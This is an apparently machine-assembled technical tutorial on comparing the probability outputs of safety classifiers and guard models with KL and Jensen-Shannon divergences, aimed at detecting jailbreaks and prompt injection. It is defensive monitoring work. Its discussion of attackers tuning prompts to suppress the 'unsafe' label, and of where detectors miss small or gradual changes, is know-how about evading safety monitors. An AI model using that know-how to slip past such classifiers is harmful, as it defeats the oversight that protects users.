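# KL, Jensen-Shannon and Bhattacharyya divergences for comparing the output distributions of safety classifiers

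## What a safety classifier outputs and what it can be compared with

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts or responses by whether they are harmful or an attack. Companies that run chatbots use one to check prompts, responses, or both, and block or review whatever it labels unsafe. When the classifier is itself a language model, developers usually call it a guard model. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label before outputting one, and the probabilities carry more information than the label. For example, two prompts with probabilities 0.99 and 0.51 of being safe are both labeled "safe".

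An attacker only needs the classifier to output the label they want. The probabilities behind that label may still be unusual, so one way to detect an attack is to measure how much they differ from a second set of probabilities. A divergence is a measure of this difference that is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The three most often suggested for this purpose are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence and the Bhattacharyya distance. All three require two probability distributions over the same labels, and many safety classifiers do not output such a distribution directly.

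### Logits, softmax and the output distribution

Take a classifier with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. For each input the network computes one raw score per label, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one. For example, logits of 2.89, 0 and 0 have exponentials of about 18, 1 and 1, so the output distribution for that input is 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Dividing all three by a number, the temperature, does change the probabilities. Because the labels exclude one another, a label can gain probability only if another loses it.

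*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a guard model that works this way. The streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, adds two small classification heads to a language model, one for the user's prompt and one for the chatbot's response. Each head applies softmax over the same three severity levels. The prompt head produces its distribution at the end of the prompt, and the response head produces a new one at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot writes.

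"Controversial" here means content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. To find such content, the team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and gave the label to items on which the two models disagreed. An operator can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For the 4-billion-parameter streaming model, switching from strict to loose raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 70.0 to 81.2 on the OpenAIModeration prompts but lowered it from 85.9 to 75.5 on the Aegis prompts.

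Each head also produces a second softmax, over harm categories such as violence or self-harm. These probabilities are poorly suited to comparison on harmless inputs because the team trained the category output only on examples whose true label was unsafe or controversial. The probabilities still sum to one for a safe prompt, but the training included no safe examples to determine how they should be divided among the categories.

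### Guard models that answer in words

Many guard models have no classification head and write their verdict as text, the way a chatbot writes an answer. The card for Meta's 2025 guard model, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes the output as the word "safe" or "unsafe", with "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazard categories involved. The sample code on the card prints only this text.

The model still computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary at the position of the verdict. These logits define a probability distribution over tokens, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can read the logits. Meta's card for the previous version, which Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page reproduces, recommends using the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" score. The newer card doesn't include this recommendation.

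The probabilities of the label tokens alone do not sum to one, because the other tokens in the vocabulary also have some probability. Renormalising fixes this by dividing each label token's probability by the total for all the label tokens. If "Yes" has probability 0.06 and "No" has 0.54, the total is 0.60 and the two-label distribution is (0.10, 0.90). Applying softmax to those two logits alone gives the same answer, and Google's sample code for the first ShieldGemma, in *shieldgemma-2b*, uses this method. The model is prompted to say whether a user's question violates a stated policy, and the code keeps only the logits for "Yes" and "No". ShieldGemma 2, a 2025 model for images, uses the same scheme, and Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives its output as the probability of the "Yes" or "No" token.

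Renormalising discards the probability assigned to tokens that are not labels, which was 0.40 in the example above. A well-trained guard model should rarely assign this much to them on ordinary inputs, so a large value may be a sign that something is wrong. Meta warns that Llama Guard 4, being a language model, may be open to prompt injection, meaning text that hijacks the model's instructions. A guard model that follows instructions in the text it is meant to classify could well put its probability on a word that is not a label. It seems sensible to log the non-label probability separately before renormalising.

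Guard models that reason before they answer raise a further difficulty. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which uses the labels "yes" and "no", has a thinking mode. In one of IBM's examples, the model writes reasoning that ends with "the score is yes" before it produces the score. By then the label is nearly certain, and its probability likely reflects the preceding sentence more than any doubt about the input. The non-thinking mode looks like the better source of a distribution. IBM's sample code requests the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which would normally include both labels, but it returns only the chosen word.

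### Separate scores for each harm category

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that checks text and images, returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, one per harm category, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide. Each score is the model's confidence that the input contains content of that category. An input can fall into several categories, so the scores need not sum to one. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.860 for "violence" and 0.377 for "violence/graphic", and all 13 scores add up to about 1.24.

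Dividing the scores by their total makes them sum to one but distorts their meaning. For the film frame, it would turn the scores for violence and graphic violence into about 0.69 and 0.30, as if the image had to be one or the other. The distortion is worse for harmless inputs. If two categories score 0.0002 and 0.0001 and the rest score zero, dividing by the total gives 0.67 and 0.33, which makes what is only rounding error look like a confident finding of harm.

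The sound approach is to treat each score s as its own two-label distribution, (s, 1 − s). The violence score becomes (0.860, 0.140), the graphic violence score becomes (0.377, 0.623), and comparing two inputs gives 13 divergences, one for each score. The operator then has to combine them, for example by taking their maximum or sum. The same applies to ShieldGemma if an operator asks it about several policies in turn, since each question has its own "Yes" and "No" probabilities.

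Some of the 13 scores may be meaningless for a given input. Seven of the categories cover only text, and according to the guide, they score 0 when a request contains only images. But in the guide's example, the film frame has a score of 0.0012 for harassment, which is a text-only category. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists a field that records which kinds of input each score applies to. Using that field to decide which categories to drop is safer than looking for zeros.

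### Four reference distributions

The second distribution in a comparison is the reference distribution. Four kinds are usual:

- **An altered copy of the input.** The operator deletes, swaps or rephrases part of the text, runs the classifier again and compares the two outputs.
- **A stored average for a label.** The operator averages the outputs for many known inputs with the same label, such as ordinary prompts that the classifier labelled safe, and compares each new output with that average.
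- **The uniform distribution.** Every label gets the same probability, one third each for three labels, which stands for complete indecision.
- **The output at another time step or from another model.** The operator compares the current output with the one a token or a turn earlier, or with the output of a second classifier that reads the same input.

The distributions that a classifier's output can be compared with differ in how much computation they need and in what can go wrong. Comparing it with the output for an altered copy of the input requires at least one more run of the classifier for every input. For this reason, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, object to defences that alter a prompt many times. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a chatbot past its safety training.) Their method uses the probabilities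 of a chatbot's first few output tokens from a single run. They observed that for a benign prompt one or two candidates usually dominate the first token, while a jailbreak spreads the probability over more candidates, bringing the distribution nearer to uniform. But they studied a chatbot choosing among all the tokens in its vocabulary, and a classifier choosing among three labels may not behave the same way.

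A stored average takes almost no work to use, but it goes out of date when the classifier changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that policies built on the category scores may need recalibration, so an average of last year's scores may need to be recomputed.

A model such as Qwen3Guard-Stream produces a distribution at every token, so its output can be compared with earlier time steps without extra runs. Comparing two classifiers is harder because their labels have to match. Llama Guard 4 has 14 hazard categories and OpenAI's endpoint has 13, and the two lists divide up harm differently. Even with matching labels, two classifiers may follow different policies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that an older guard model, WildGuard, agrees well with one set of human labels but is much too strict when measured against another. Two classifiers can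 therefore diverge because their developers define harm differently, even when there is no attack.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Whatever the reference, the detector reduces the comparison to one score per input and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen. In most designs, a high divergence is suspicious. If a low divergence is suspicious instead, the operator can negate it and apply the same rule. This threshold is separate from the one the classifier uses to pick its label, and an input can easily exceed one threshold but not the other.

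At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 show why the false positive rate matters. In Meta's in-house test of English chatbot responses, the model caught 69% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 responses were unsafe, the model would catch 69 of them at those rates but also flag 1,089 safe ones, so about 94% of its flags would be mistakes. The same calculation applies to a divergence detector wherever attacks are rare.

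Both rates also depend on the test data, so a different mix of inputs would have given different rates for the same detector. Candogan and colleagues took their benign inputs from two public collections and used only attack prompts that had already succeeded against the chatbot in question.

The usual measure that does not depend on any one threshold is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting half. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three benign inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 usually means that the detector's scores are reversed, with higher scores indicating benign inputs.

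A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at low false positive rates. If a tenth of benign inputs score above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.90. But any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags that top tenth of benign inputs, so an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% will catch no attacks.

### Two changes to compare

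In the example used for all three divergences, a three-label classifier gives a prompt the output distribution P = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The operator compares P with one of two reference distributions, which might be the classifier's outputs for two altered copies of the prompt.

| | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Case A reference | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
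| Case B reference | 0.949999 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |

In Case A, 0.30 of the probability has moved from safe to controversial, and the probability of unsafe is unchanged. In Case B, only about 0.05 has moved, but the probability of unsafe has fallen by a factor of 50,000, from one in twenty to one in a million. The most probable label is "safe" throughout, so an operator who looked only at labels would see no change in either case.

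Merging labels can also hide a difference between distributions. In loose mode, where controversial counts as safe, P and the Case A reference both become (0.95, 0.05), so every divergence between them is zero. In strict mode the Case A difference remains, but Case B becomes a smaller change, from (0.90, 0.10) to roughly (0.95, 0.05), and these figures don't show that the probability of the unsafe label has fallen almost to zero.

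It is unclear which change should worry the operator more. In Case A, a small edit reduced the classifier's probability that the prompt is safe by a third. Perhaps the prompt had been tuned word by word to look harmless and the edit undid that tuning, or perhaps the edit merely garbled an innocent sentence. In Case B, the edit lowered the probability that the prompt is unsafe from 0.05 to 0.000001. The edit may have deleted the words that carried the attack. It might equally be that 0.05 was already too low to matter, so the drop has no practical importance.

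## KL divergence and the order of its arguments

The KL divergence between two output distributions depends on which one comes first. In one order, Case B is the larger of the two changes. In the other order, Case A is larger by a wide margin. For distributions P and Q over the same labels, the definition is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that P and Q give to label i. Using the natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. Here P is the output for the input under test and Q is the reference distribution.

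### Average evidence per label

The formula comes from the problem of telling two populations apart. Suppose someone draws a label at random from either P or Q without saying which. The ratio p_i/q_i is how many times as probable that label is under P as under Q. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood ratio, is positive if the label is evidence for P and negative if it is evidence for Q. Over independent draws, these logarithms add up to the total evidence. KL(P‖Q) is the average log-likelihood ratio per draw when the labels come from P.

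In Case A, P assigns probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and the reference assigns (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). Drawing "safe" favours P by ln(0.90/0.60), or 0.405 nats. Drawing "controversial" favours the reference by 1.946 nats, because that label is seven times as probable there. Drawing "unsafe" favours neither. If the labels come from P, the average evidence for P is 0.90 × 0.405 − 0.05 × 1.946 = 0.268 nats per draw. The average total reaches 4.6 nats, which corresponds to odds of 100 to 1, after about 17 draws.

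Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Claude Shannon's definition of information and used it to measure how much two populations differ. By their measure, the difference is greater the more easily the best available test can tell the populations apart. According to the section *Reference posterior distributions* of a Bayesian statistics textbook, they used the log-likelihood ratio to define the mean information in data.

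A classifier computes its whole distribution at once, so the draws are imaginary, but they help explain what KL divergence measures. It measures how easily one could tell the two distributions apart, not how dangerous the difference is. If the 0.30 in Case A had moved from safe to unsafe instead of to controversial, the reference would be (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) and the KL divergence would still be 0.268. The formula ignores what the labels mean, so an operator who cares more about one label has to look at that label's probability separately.

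### Why KL is never negative but can be infinite

A single label's term can be negative, as the one for "controversial" is in Case A, but the total can't. The proof uses the fact that ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q_i/p_i and summing over the labels to which P gives some probability,

−KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_i ln(q_i / p_i) ≤ Σ p_i (q_i / p_i − 1) = Σ q_i − Σ p_i ≤ 0

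The last step holds because the p_i sum to one and the q_i sum to at most one. The total is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This result is Gibbs' inequality.

KL divergence cannot be negative when the probabilities in each distribution sum to one, so a clearly negative value indicates a mistake. If an operator forgets to renormalise a guard model's probabilities of 0.06 for "Yes" and 0.54 for "No" and compares them with the reference (0.10, 0.90), the formula gives −0.306. The correct value is zero, because the renormalised probabilities equal the reference.

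Under the usual convention, given in TU Berlin's *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)*, a label with zero probability in P contributes nothing to the divergence, and a label with positive probability in P but zero in Q makes it infinite. The divergence is infinite in the second case because drawing such a label proves that the draw did not come from Q, and P will eventually produce one, whether the label's probability is 0.05 or one in a billion. In theory, softmax never produces an exact zero, so infinities usually come from rounding or from a hand-written reference distribution.

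### Adding categories and merging labels

If a classifier answers two independent questions about an input, the KL divergence for the pair of answers is the sum of the divergences for the two questions. This is because the probability of each pair is the product of the two answers' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores 13 harm categories, so comparing two sets of its outputs gives 13 divergences. If the answers for the categories are independent for a given input, the sum of the 13 KL divergences equals the KL divergence between the two full sets of answers. This is a reason to prefer the sum to the maximum, but harm categories overlap, so the sum can count the same change twice.

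The film frame in OpenAI's guide scored 0.860 for violence and 0.377 for graphic violence. Suppose an altered copy scored 0.60 and 0.20. With the original scores as the first argument, the KL divergence is 0.163 for violence and 0.083 for graphic violence, a total of 0.246. But if every graphically violent image also counts as violent, an image can only be graphically violent, violent but not graphic, or neither. The KL divergence over those three outcomes is 0.183, so the sum overstates the change by about a third.

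Merging labels cannot increase the divergence. Kullback and Leibler proved more generally that no statistical operation on a sample can increase the information in it, and that the information stays the same only if the operation keeps everything relevant to telling the populations apart. Merging labels therefore leaves the divergence unchanged only if the ratio p_i/q_i is the same for every label in the merged group.

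Merging labels can lower the divergence enough to reverse a comparison. With all three labels, KL(P‖Q) is 0.268 for Case A and 0.492 for Case B. In strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, it falls to 0.226 for Case A and 0.021 for Case B. The drop is larger in Case B because nearly all of its divergence came from the unsafe label, which strict mode merges with the controversial label, whose probability was much higher and had not changed.

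How much KL divergence is lost depends on which labels the operator merges. A blog post, *Kullback and Leibler* (2014), works through an example of this from the end of Kullback and Leibler's paper. One distribution is uniform over four categories and the other is (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10). The observer learns only which of two groups an observation fell into. Converted to nats, the KL divergence with the uniform distribution first is 0.239 before grouping. Grouping the first two categories together and the last two together leaves 0.223 nats. Separating the second category from the other three leaves only 0.006 nats, because that grouping combines the category where the skewed distribution most exceeds the uniform one with the two where it is lower.

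### The two orders on the worked cases

The contributions of each label show why the order matters:

| | Case A, KL(P‖Q) | Case A, KL(Q‖P) | Case B, KL(P‖Q) | Case B, KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.365 | −0.243 | −0.049 | 0.051 |
| Controversial | −0.097 | 0.681 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0.541 | −0.00001 |
| Total | 0.268 | 0.438 | 0.492 | 0.051 |

KL(P‖Q) is nearly twice as large for Case B as for Case A, but KL(Q‖P) is more than eight times as large for Case A as for Case B. A threshold of 0.3 would flag only Case B using KL(P‖Q) and only Case A using KL(Q‖P).

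Swapping the arguments reverses the sign of each label's logarithm without changing its size, but it changes the label's weight, which is its probability under the first argument. In Case B, the logarithm for "unsafe" is about 10.8 in size. Its term is the largest in the sum when P comes first and the weight is 0.05, but it is negligible when the reference comes first and the weight is 0.000001.

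If labels are drawn from P, one in twenty is "unsafe", and each "unsafe" label favours P by 50,000 to 1. If they are drawn from the Case B reference, only one in a million is "unsafe". Almost all the others are either "safe", which favours the reference by only about 0.054 nats, or "controversial", which favours neither distribution.

KL divergence with the test output as its first argument is high when that output puts probability on a label that has almost none in the reference. If the reference comes first, the divergence is high when the test output gives almost no probability to a label that is likely in the reference.

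If an operator compares new outputs with an average for ordinary safe prompts, in which "unsafe" has almost no probability, putting the test output first gives a high score to any prompt that makes "unsafe" noticeably more probable. Now suppose an attacker has tuned a prompt until its output is (0.949999, 0.05, 0.000001), and a small edit breaks the tuning and changes the output to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). These are the Case B distributions with their roles exchanged. The KL divergence is 0.051 with the original prompt's output first and 0.492 with the edited prompt's output first. The second order looks better for finding suppressed labels, although an innocent prompt whose meaning changed in the edit could produce the same numbers.

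Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, under which going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Suppose a two-label classifier's output moves from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.50) and then to (0.10, 0.90). With the later output as the first argument, the two steps have divergences of 0.511 and 0.368, for a total of 0.879. Comparing the last output directly with the first gives 1.758, twice as much. A detector that compares each token's output only with the previous token's could therefore miss a gradual change that a comparison with the starting point would catch.

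### A one-hot target in a published training loss

The order matters even more when the reference contains zeros. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, detect jailbreaks by checking whether a chatbot gives an unusually low probability to its most likely first token. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection, adds an instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt to widen the gap between benign prompts and jailbreaks. In one variant, they replace the instruction's words with numbers that they adjust by training.

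Training adjusts these numbers to minimise a quantity called the loss. For a jailbreak, the printed loss is the KL divergence of the chatbot's first-token distribution from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For a benign prompt, the reference is a one-hot distribution, which gives one token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. That token is the one to which the chatbot assigns the highest probability when it is given the prompt without the instruction.

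Let M be the chatbot's first-token distribution with the instruction, O the one-hot distribution and t the chosen token. The paper puts M first:

KL(M‖O) = m_t ln(m_t / 1) + Σ_{i≠t} m_i ln(m_i / 0)

Every term in the second sum is infinite if m_i is positive. The loss is therefore infinite unless the two distributions are identical, and softmax prevents that. Training can't make progress with this loss because it is infinite whether the chatbot gives the chosen token a probability of 0.50 or 0.99.

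In the reverse order, the zeros in O remove every term but one:

KL(O‖M) = 1 × ln(1 / m_t) = −ln m_t

This divergence is finite and falls from 0.693 when the chatbot gives the chosen token a probability of 0.50 to 0.010 when it gives a probability of 0.99. Minimising it raises the probability of the chosen token, which is what Chen and colleagues intended for benign prompts. Developers routinely train classifiers with the same quantity, which they call cross-entropy. The loss for jailbreaks doesn't become infinite, because a uniform distribution contains no zeros.

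The training evidently worked, since the learned instruction raised the AUROC against AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 0.80 to 0.997 on the chatbot Vicuna 7B. The code therefore probably minimised something finite, and a software convention may explain why the paper's formula differs. The KL function in the machine-learning library PyTorch takes the model's output as its first argument and the target as its second, but computes KL(target‖model). Copying the order of the arguments from the code into a formula would give the formula in the paper, while the code computed −ln m_t. The code may instead have replaced the zeros in O with small positive numbers, which would make the printed order finite. The formula alone doesn't show what the code computed, so anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

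The same convention can confuse an operator who builds a detector. If P is the model output and the Case A reference is the target, the PyTorch function should return 0.438, not 0.268. The function also expects the logarithms of the model's probabilities, and it returns a negative number if given the probabilities themselves. By default, it averages over the labels instead of adding them, which turns 0.438 into 0.146 for a single comparison. Testing the code on Case A before using it on real data would reveal all three mistakes.

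### The sum of both orders

An operator who has no reason to prefer one order can add the two together. The result is the Jeffreys divergence:

J(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i / q_i)

Swapping P and Q leaves J unchanged, and no label's term is negative. J is 0.705 for Case A and 0.544 for Case B, so Case A now looks worse. But J doesn't show how much the two orders differ for Case B, where 0.492 of the 0.544 comes from KL(P‖Q).

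Kullback and Leibler used "divergence" between two populations to mean this sum, not the one-way quantity now named after them. They noted that the statistician Harold Jeffreys had already considered the sum for choosing prior probabilities. The entry *Jeffreys distance* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a different formula, Σ (√p_i − √q_i)². Its value is 0.166 for Case A and 0.050 for Case B, and it can never exceed 2, so a threshold chosen for one formula would not work for the other.

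The blog post *Kullback and Leibler* suggests taking the smaller of the two KL values, one for each order, as a more cautious alternative to their sum. The smaller value is a lower bound on how fast evidence builds up on average, whichever distribution the labels come from. A detector using it would flag an input only when both values exceed the threshold. Case A would score 0.268 and Case B 0.051, so the operator would have fewer false alarms from rare labels but could miss an attack that changes only a rare label.

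J, the sum of the KL divergences in both orders, has no upper bound, and it is infinite whenever a label has zero probability under one distribution and positive probability under the other. If the Case B reference were (0.95, 0.05, 0), J would be infinite, although KL(Q‖P) would still be only 0.051.

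## Jensen-Shannon divergence and its upper limit

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence has the same value in both orders and is never infinite. Instead of comparing P directly with Q, it compares each of them with their average, M:

M = (P + Q) / 2

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M gives every label at least half the probability that either P or Q gives it. The ratios p_i/m_i and q_i/m_i therefore can't exceed 2, and their logarithms can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. Each KL divergence is an average of these logarithms, so JS can't exceed ln 2 either. If Q gives zero probability to a label that P does not, M still gives that label half its probability under P, which avoids the division by zero that makes KL(P‖Q) infinite. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) includes a proof that JS reaches ln 2 only when P and Q have no label in common.

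Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces the name "Jensen-Shannon divergence" to Jianhua Lin's 1991 paper *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*. Lin also defined an "L-divergence", which adds the two KL terms without halving them and is therefore exactly twice JS. A threshold chosen for one needs converting before use with the other. Two published detectors of manipulated inputs, MagNet and DistriBlock, use JS.

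### The two cases

For Case A, the last two columns give each label's contribution to KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where Q is the reference:

| | P | Q | M | p ln(p/m) | q ln(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.164 | −0.134 |
| Controversial | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.069 | 0.196 |
| Unsafe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.062 |

The mean of the two totals is 0.078, about 11% of the maximum. The two contributions in each row always add up to zero or more, so an operator can see how much of the score each label accounts for. Here "controversial" accounts for about four-fifths of the score.

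JS for Case B is only 0.018. KL(P‖Q) was larger for Case B than for the other case because the logarithm for "unsafe" was 10.8. In JS that logarithm is at most 0.693, and it has a weight of 0.05. JS is still 0.018 if the reference's probability for "unsafe" is exactly zero instead of one in a million.

JS also has limits that depend on how much probability has moved. Let T be that amount, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. The bounds in *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* then become

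T²/2 ≤ JS(P, Q) ≤ T ln 2

In Case B, T is about 0.05, so JS could not exceed 0.035. In Case A, T is 0.30, so JS had to be at least 0.045. Any shift of 0.30 therefore gives a higher JS than any shift of 0.05, however rare the affected labels are. This suits an operator who wants to ignore small changes in probability, but it is a drawback if the attack's only effect is a small change in the probability of the unsafe label.

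### Information about a coin toss

An equivalent formula uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a draw from a distribution is. The entropy of P is H(P) = −Σ p_i ln p_i. It is zero when one label is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. In terms of entropy,

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

For Case A, H(M) is 0.687, H(P) is 0.394 and H(Q) is 0.824. The mean of H(P) and H(Q) is 0.609, and subtracting it from 0.687 gives 0.078 again.

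Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws a label from P if it lands heads and from Q if it lands tails, and reveals only the label. JS is the average information the label gives about the coin. Before seeing the label, an observer has an uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In Case A, seeing "safe" raises the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.60, "controversial" lowers it to 0.125, and "unsafe" leaves it at 0.50. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.615 nats, so JS is 0.078 nats.

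This also explains the upper limit, because a fair coin has only ln 2 of uncertainty to remove. A single label removes all of it when no label is possible under both P and Q. KL divergence has no such limit because it measures the strength of the evidence for P over Q, and the odds in favour of P can be arbitrarily large.

### The square root as a distance

JS itself does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In the earlier example of gradual change, the two-label outputs were (0.90, 0.10), (0.50, 0.50) and (0.10, 0.90). Each step has a JS of 0.102, and the two steps total 0.203, which is less than the JS of 0.368 between the first and last outputs. The square root of JS does satisfy the inequality. In this example, each step is 0.319, and the total of 0.638 is greater than the direct distance of 0.607.

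Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, proved that the square root of JS is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only for equal distributions and obeys the triangle inequality. By contrast, Nielsen notes that no positive power of the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, is a metric.

The triangle inequality is useful when a classifier produces an output at every token. If the square root of JS between the first output and the latest is 0.6, the distances between successive outputs must add up to at least 0.6, so a detector that keeps a running total can't miss a gradual change. But the total also grows when the output fluctuates around the same point, so a high total doesn't prove that the output has moved far from where it started.

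The triangle inequality also speeds up searches. Suppose an operator stores the outputs for many known attacks and wants to find the one nearest to a new output. If the new output is 0.1 from some landmark distribution and a stored output is 0.5 from it, the two outputs are at least 0.4 apart. If the search has already found a stored output less than 0.4 from the new one, it can skip this one without computing the distance. According to *Metrics Defined by Bregman Divergences*, arranging N stored items in a tree that uses this rule reduces the comparisons from N to about log₂ N, or roughly 20 for a million items.

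*Hilbert Exclusion* (2016) describes a search method that relies on a stronger property of the same distance, namely that any four distributions can be represented by four points in ordinary three-dimensional space with the distances between them preserved. With three labels, though, each comparison takes so little computation that a plain search is probably fast enough. The method is more useful for distributions over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

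Software can return either JS or its square root. The `jensenshannon` function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root, which is 0.280 for Case A and 0.133 for Case B. An operator who applied a JS threshold of 0.10 to these values would flag both cases, although neither has a JS above 0.10. The function also lets the user choose the base of the logarithm. *Hilbert Exclusion* uses base 2, which raises the maximum JS from 0.693 to 1 and the square root for Case A from 0.280 to 0.336.

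SciPy's function also divides each input by its total if the probabilities don't sum to one. This is convenient for a guard model's label-token probabilities, but the function also normalizes the 13 separate scores from OpenAI's moderation endpoint without warning.

### Extreme differences look alike

Pairs of distributions that barely overlap all score close to ln 2. In the table below, a two-label classifier's output is compared with its mirror image, in which the two probabilities have changed places:

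| Output | Mirror image | KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 4.50 | 0.637 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.001, 0.999) | 6.89 | 0.685 |
| (0.999999, 0.000001) | (0.000001, 0.999999) | 13.82 | 0.693 |

KL doubles between the last two rows, while JS rises by only 0.008. JS still ranks the pairs correctly, but small errors in the probabilities could easily reverse their order. JS is exactly ln 2 for any two distributions that don't overlap, so it can't rank such pairs.

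This matters if the operator wants to send the most extreme inputs to human reviewers first. It matters less for deciding whether to flag an input, because all three pairs would exceed any sensible threshold. It also can't affect a comparison in which the most probable label stays the same. With three labels, the most probable one has a probability of at least one third, so if P and Q agree on it, they overlap by at least one third, T is at most two thirds and JS is at most 0.462. A score above 0.462 therefore means that the most probable label has changed, which an operator can see without computing a divergence.

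### Summing over harm categories

Unlike KL divergences, JS divergences don't add up over independent questions. If the answers are independent under both P and Q, each joint distribution is a product. But M, the average of these two products, is generally not a product, so the answers are generally not independent under M.

In an extreme example, two categories both change from certainly absent to certainly present. Each has a JS of 0.693, so the sum is 1.386. But the JS for the pair of answers is 0.693, because the first answer already shows how the coin landed and the second adds no information. For independent answers, the sum is never lower than the JS of the full set, and the difference is exactly the information about the coin that the answers repeat.

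For small changes, the excess is small. In the earlier example of the film frame and its altered copy, JS is 0.044 for violence and 0.019 for graphic violence, and the unrounded values add up to 0.064. If the two answers were independent, JS for the pair would be 0.062.

Real harm categories are not independent, so the sum can also be too low. Suppose two answers always agree under P and always disagree under Q, while each is "yes" half the time under both distributions. Each answer alone has the same distribution under P and Q, so the sum is zero, but JS for the pair is ln 2. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) shows that if each term covers a category together with the categories it directly depends on, the full JS is at most 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the sum. The moderation endpoint returns only a separate score for each category, so an operator can't compute these joint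 terms from its output.

Summing the 13 separate values is still a reasonable way to score a change. The sum is symmetric, finite and zero only when all the scores are equal, and its square root still obeys the triangle inequality. However, it can no longer be interpreted as information about one coin toss. Its upper limit also rises from 0.693 to 13 × 0.693, or about 9.01, so it needs its own threshold. Dividing by 13 restores the limit of 0.693, but a complete reversal in a single category then scores only 0.053, less than Case A.

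### More than two distributions

The entropy formula extends to any number of distributions. For P₁ to Pₙ with average M,

JS(P₁, …, Pₙ) = H(M) − (1/n) Σ H(P_k) = (1/n) Σ KL(P_k‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence of n distributions gives an operator one number for the outputs of a prompt and all its altered copies. For P and the references of Cases A and B, it is 0.091. Its upper limit is ln n, the uncertainty in choosing one of the n distributions at random. With three labels, it also can't exceed ln 3, or 1.099, however many copies there are.

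Robin Sibson reached the same quantity by another route in 1969, as Nielsen explains. He looked for the single distribution C with the lowest mean KL(P_k‖C), and the answer is the average M. For any other choice of C,

(1/n) Σ KL(P_k‖C) = JS(P₁, …, Pₙ) + KL(M‖C)

If the P_k are the outputs for the altered copies and C is the output for the original prompt, the first term measures how much the copies disagree with one another and the second measures how far their average is from the original. Both terms are needed because, if every edit turns P into the Case A reference, the copies' JS is zero while the second term is 0.438. An operator who uses only JS should therefore include the original among the distributions.

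JS for a large group of similar outputs can be low even when one output is unusual. If nine outputs equal P and one equals the Case A reference, JS for all ten is 0.036, less than half the 0.078 between P and the reference alone. Keeping the largest pairwise value as well would reveal the difference.

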